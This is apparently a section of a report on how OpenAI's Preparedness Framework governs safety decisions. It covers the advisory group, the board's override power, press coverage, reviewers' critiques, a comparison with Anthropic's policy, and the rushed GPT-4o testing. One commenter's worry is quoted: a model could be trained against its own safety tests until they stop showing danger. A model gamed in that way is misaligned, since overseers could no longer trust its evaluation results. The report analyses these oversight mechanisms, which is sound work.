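OpenAI also changed the board's part in the process on 28 May 2024, when it announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who had by then regained his board seat, led the committee. Madry, Weng and three other senior employees were also members. The committee was a poor check on Altman, the chief executive, because he helped lead it and five of its members worked for him.

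The committee reviewed OpenAI's safety practices for 90 days and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. The board adopted its recommendations in September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, serving with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would no longer be a member.

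The new committee receives briefings on the safety tests for major models and can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns. This partly fixes the timing problem in the beta framework, where the board's clearest power was to reverse a decision Leadership had already made. But the committee holds this power "along with the full board", and OpenAI did not say whether the committee can order a delay alone.

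The 2025 framework leaves a similar gap. The committee can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports, but only the full board, which includes Altman, can reverse those decisions.

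## How the framework was announced and received

OpenAI released the framework on Monday 18 December 2023 as a summary on its website and a 27-page PDF marked "Beta". The company and Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, each posted a thread about it on Twitter. Madry gave interviews to Bloomberg, Axios and the Washington Post. The SAG was a small part of this publicity, and the summary's one-sentence description of it did not quite match the PDF.

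### One group, two descriptions

According to the summary, the SAG would "review all reports and send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board", but in the PDF the Preparedness team sends its monthly report directly to the SAG, Leadership and the Board. LatestLY's *ChatGPT Developer OpenAI Expands Its Internal Safety Processes* (2023) quoted the summary the next day.

The difference matters most to the directors. Read literally, the summary has reports reach the board through the SAG, so a slow or timid group could delay bad news, which it could not do under the PDF. The summary's sentence also omits the group's main job, recommending what to do.

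The summary also differed from the PDF in smaller ways. In the summary, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness team would conduct the safety drills, without mentioning that the SAG calls for them, and that OpenAI would "expect to have audits conducted". In the PDF, it wrote that outsiders "will" audit the results. All the differences look like the result of hasty summarizing, and the PDF is the actual policy. OpenAI described the SAG better in a later safety update, as a group that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and "makes recommendations ahead of deployment".

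Madry's own account was also closer to the PDF, since he told Bloomberg that the group would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* reported him as saying that the guidelines largely formalised what OpenAI already did. He and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months.

The Preparedness team, which would supply most of the SAG's evidence, had four people at the time, including Madry. He told Axios, in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, that he wanted 15 to 20. He hoped that "everyone will do some form of this" and that the approach could serve as a model for regulation. In the Washington Post story, which the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted, Madry said he was looking for national security experts and for people who would ask themselves, "How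 can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" The team had begun talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

### The board took the headlines

Most reporters led with the board's power to overrule Altman, which was a fair choice a month after the old board dismissed him. Bloomberg gave the SAG two sentences. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) gave it one, which followed the summary and described the SAG as a group that reviews reports and passes them on. Thorbecke's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, for CNN, did not mention it, and neither did Axios or the Washington Post. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* correctly called it an advisory body.

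Some outlets misstated the powers the framework gave each group. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) is wrong because the Preparedness team can only report and the SAG can only recommend. The article's opening sentence attributes the veto to the board, and the text never names the SAG. The summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from the policy archive AGORA, credits the Preparedness team and the SAG with overseeing "safety measures and decision-making". This overstates the SAG's role, since it has no authority over Leadership's decisions.

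DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, covered the SAG better than most of the press did. It reported that the chief executive appoints the members for a year at a time and can override them, though it once called the group the "Safety Authority Group". But it misstated the release rule. Under the framework, OpenAI can release a model that starts at "high" if safeguards bring it down to "medium". The newsletter said OpenAI would not release a model rated "high" or "critical" before mitigation, or "medium" or above after it. That rule would have barred the release of o1, which OpenAI rated "medium" in two categories. The newsletter also described the Preparedness team as changing the risk categories by itself, when such changes have to go through the SAG and Leadership.

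Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* doubted that the board would use its new power. It argued that the old directors had mostly been researchers and advocates of AI safety, while the new ones were "big fans of Altman" from politics and business. Nearly all of the company's roughly 700 employees had also been ready to leave with him, which would make any director hesitate to use that power. Madry told the Washington Post that he believed the board took the risks seriously.

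Gizmodo's description fits Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers better than the third director, Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. But its worry about the balance of power has held up well. Gizmodo noted that Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, so management no longer had the final say, but by May 2024 Altman was a director again.

### Praise for the thresholds, mostly retracted

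People who follow AI safety closely gave the framework its most careful readings, and they focused far more on the risk thresholds than on the SAG. In *OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong published on the day of the release, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote, "I think today is a good day for AI safety." He liked the basic design, in which a company tests for dangerous capabilities and publicly commits to what it will do about the results.

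A day later he added a note to his post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*: "praise mostly retracted; oops." He had decided that the "high" and "critical" thresholds were so high that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone" without being "critical" in any category. In the edited post, he still preferred the framework to having none and hoped OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version.

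OpenAI did so only in part. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the 2025 version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the biological and chemical thresholds stronger and the cyber ones essentially unchanged. The "critical" threshold for AI research had risen from conducting research fully autonomously in 2023 to either being a "superhuman" research scientist or speeding up progress fivefold for several months in 2025.

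Zvi's long review of the beta version, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was more favorable overall. He wrote that the framework had "exceeded expectations", although he found it vague and would have set many thresholds lower. When Tejal Patwardhan of the Preparedness team praised OpenAI for shipping "so hard on safety", he replied that he was not ready to go that far.

His strongest objection was to the rule on further development, which lets OpenAI keep training a model with "critical" capabilities if safeguards reduce the risk to "high". He argued that nobody knows that the training itself is safe at that point, so the company should stop before a model reaches that level. This is a good objection, though the beta framework does require OpenAI to act on forecasts. But in practice, OpenAI recognised the danger of critical cyber capabilities in Astra only after testing the model.

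Commenters on Stein-Perlman's post also disagreed about what counts as a safeguard. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether OpenAI would train a model against its own tests until they stopped showing a danger. If so, he thought the framework would probably do more harm than having no plan. Another commenter replied that some tests are hard to game, and that it is real evidence of safety if skilled attackers cannot get past the safeguards. Both points matter for the SAG, because its members have to judge whether a drop from "high" to "medium" is genuine.

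### Who should be able to say no?

The reviewers approved of the board's role. Stein-Perlman called it a rare case of a leading AI company giving its directors specific information, or any specific power besides firing the chief executive. Zvi called the board's override "very good", but asked how OpenAI would keep the directors informed and make them feel able to use it. His doubt, unlike Gizmodo's, did not depend on who the directors were.

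Zvi was less happy with the SAG's position. The procedure treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way, and nobody below the chief executive could block either. He wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board all to sign off before a risky release, or before training continued past a checkpoint. He also wanted each of them to have a "big red button" to stop things immediately in an emergency. He wanted some members from outside the company, similar to what the audience member at Madry's talk had asked for.

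His example was the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched in 1986 against the warnings of engineers who could advise but had no veto. The example only partly supports him, because the engineers' employer, a contractor, did have a formal say in the launch. Its managers withdrew their objection under pressure from NASA, and a SAG with a veto could give in to pressure in the same way.

Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, published on 2 January, proposed a narrower change that would give the SAG Chair and the head of Preparedness a veto each. If either thought a model had an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, OpenAI would not develop or deploy it. This seems more practical, because two named people would find it harder than a committee to avoid responsibility, and they would know the evidence best. But it would not help other SAG members who disagreed with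 a Chair's decision not to use the veto.

Akash's post also praised the fast track for letting the Preparedness team go directly to Leadership, but these requests actually go to the SAG. Akash wanted safety drills at least five times a year, and ideally every month.

OpenAI adopted none of these proposals in its 2025 framework, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still left "final decisions" to Leadership.

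### Was it better than Anthropic's policy?

All three reviewers compared the framework with the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published in September. They preferred OpenAI's in some respects and Anthropic's in others:

| | OpenAI's beta framework | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective computing power | At every fourfold increase |
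| Margin for error | Forecasts, but no fixed margin | Tests that trigger slightly below the level of concern |
| Meaning of "deployment" | Release outside the company | Also includes internal use |
| Protection against theft | General security controls, with few specifics | For its next class of models, a stated standard against both ordinary thieves and states |
| The board | Gets reports and can reverse decisions | Approves changes to the policy and gets test results |

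The narrow meaning of "deployment" is a serious gap. OpenAI could use a model at "high" risk inside the company without breaking the deployment rule, and Akash worried that a model able to do original machine-learning work might set off runaway progress there. Stein-Perlman raised a similar concern that if OpenAI had to share its models with its partner Microsoft, Microsoft might release one that OpenAI's rules would have held back. The framework does not mention Microsoft, so the SAG had no stated role in such a case.

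Neither policy was clearly better on decision rights. OpenAI's directors could overturn a particular release, which is the more direct power. But Anthropic's directors had to approve any change to the rules in advance, while OpenAI's could only reverse a change afterwards. The reviewers did not compare the SAG with any similar group at Anthropic.

OpenAI did present its framework better. Akash estimated about an 80% chance that policymakers would find its document much clearer. Several readers also preferred the name, because they thought "responsible scaling" implies that scaling can be done responsibly, while "preparedness" makes people ask what they should prepare for. FAS later agreed that the name conveyed the idea more clearly.

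### The first real test

Zvi had warned that the framework "relies upon honoring its spirit", and that OpenAI could easily ignore its outside checks and drills if it did not take them seriously. The framework's first major test came in May 2024 with GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, found that testers had rushed the evaluations through in one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of the paper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

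The Preparedness team had warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results, which left it little time to form its advice. None of the early reviewers had foreseen this problem. They had worried that the chief executive might reject the group's advice. A required sign-off like the one Zvi and Akash wanted would have helped, because members could have withheld it until they had read the evidence properly.

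OpenAI's defense has some merit. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, and that the team had rehearsed them in advance. In April the representative had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if anything alarming turned up, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This sensible precaution suggests that the leaders were willing to change the product, though perhaps not the launch date. But the representative also admitted that "this (was) just not the best way to do it."

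Leike, who had helped publicise the framework in December, resigned days after the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. A year later, Zvi was still complaining that OpenAI had released recent models after very short testing periods.
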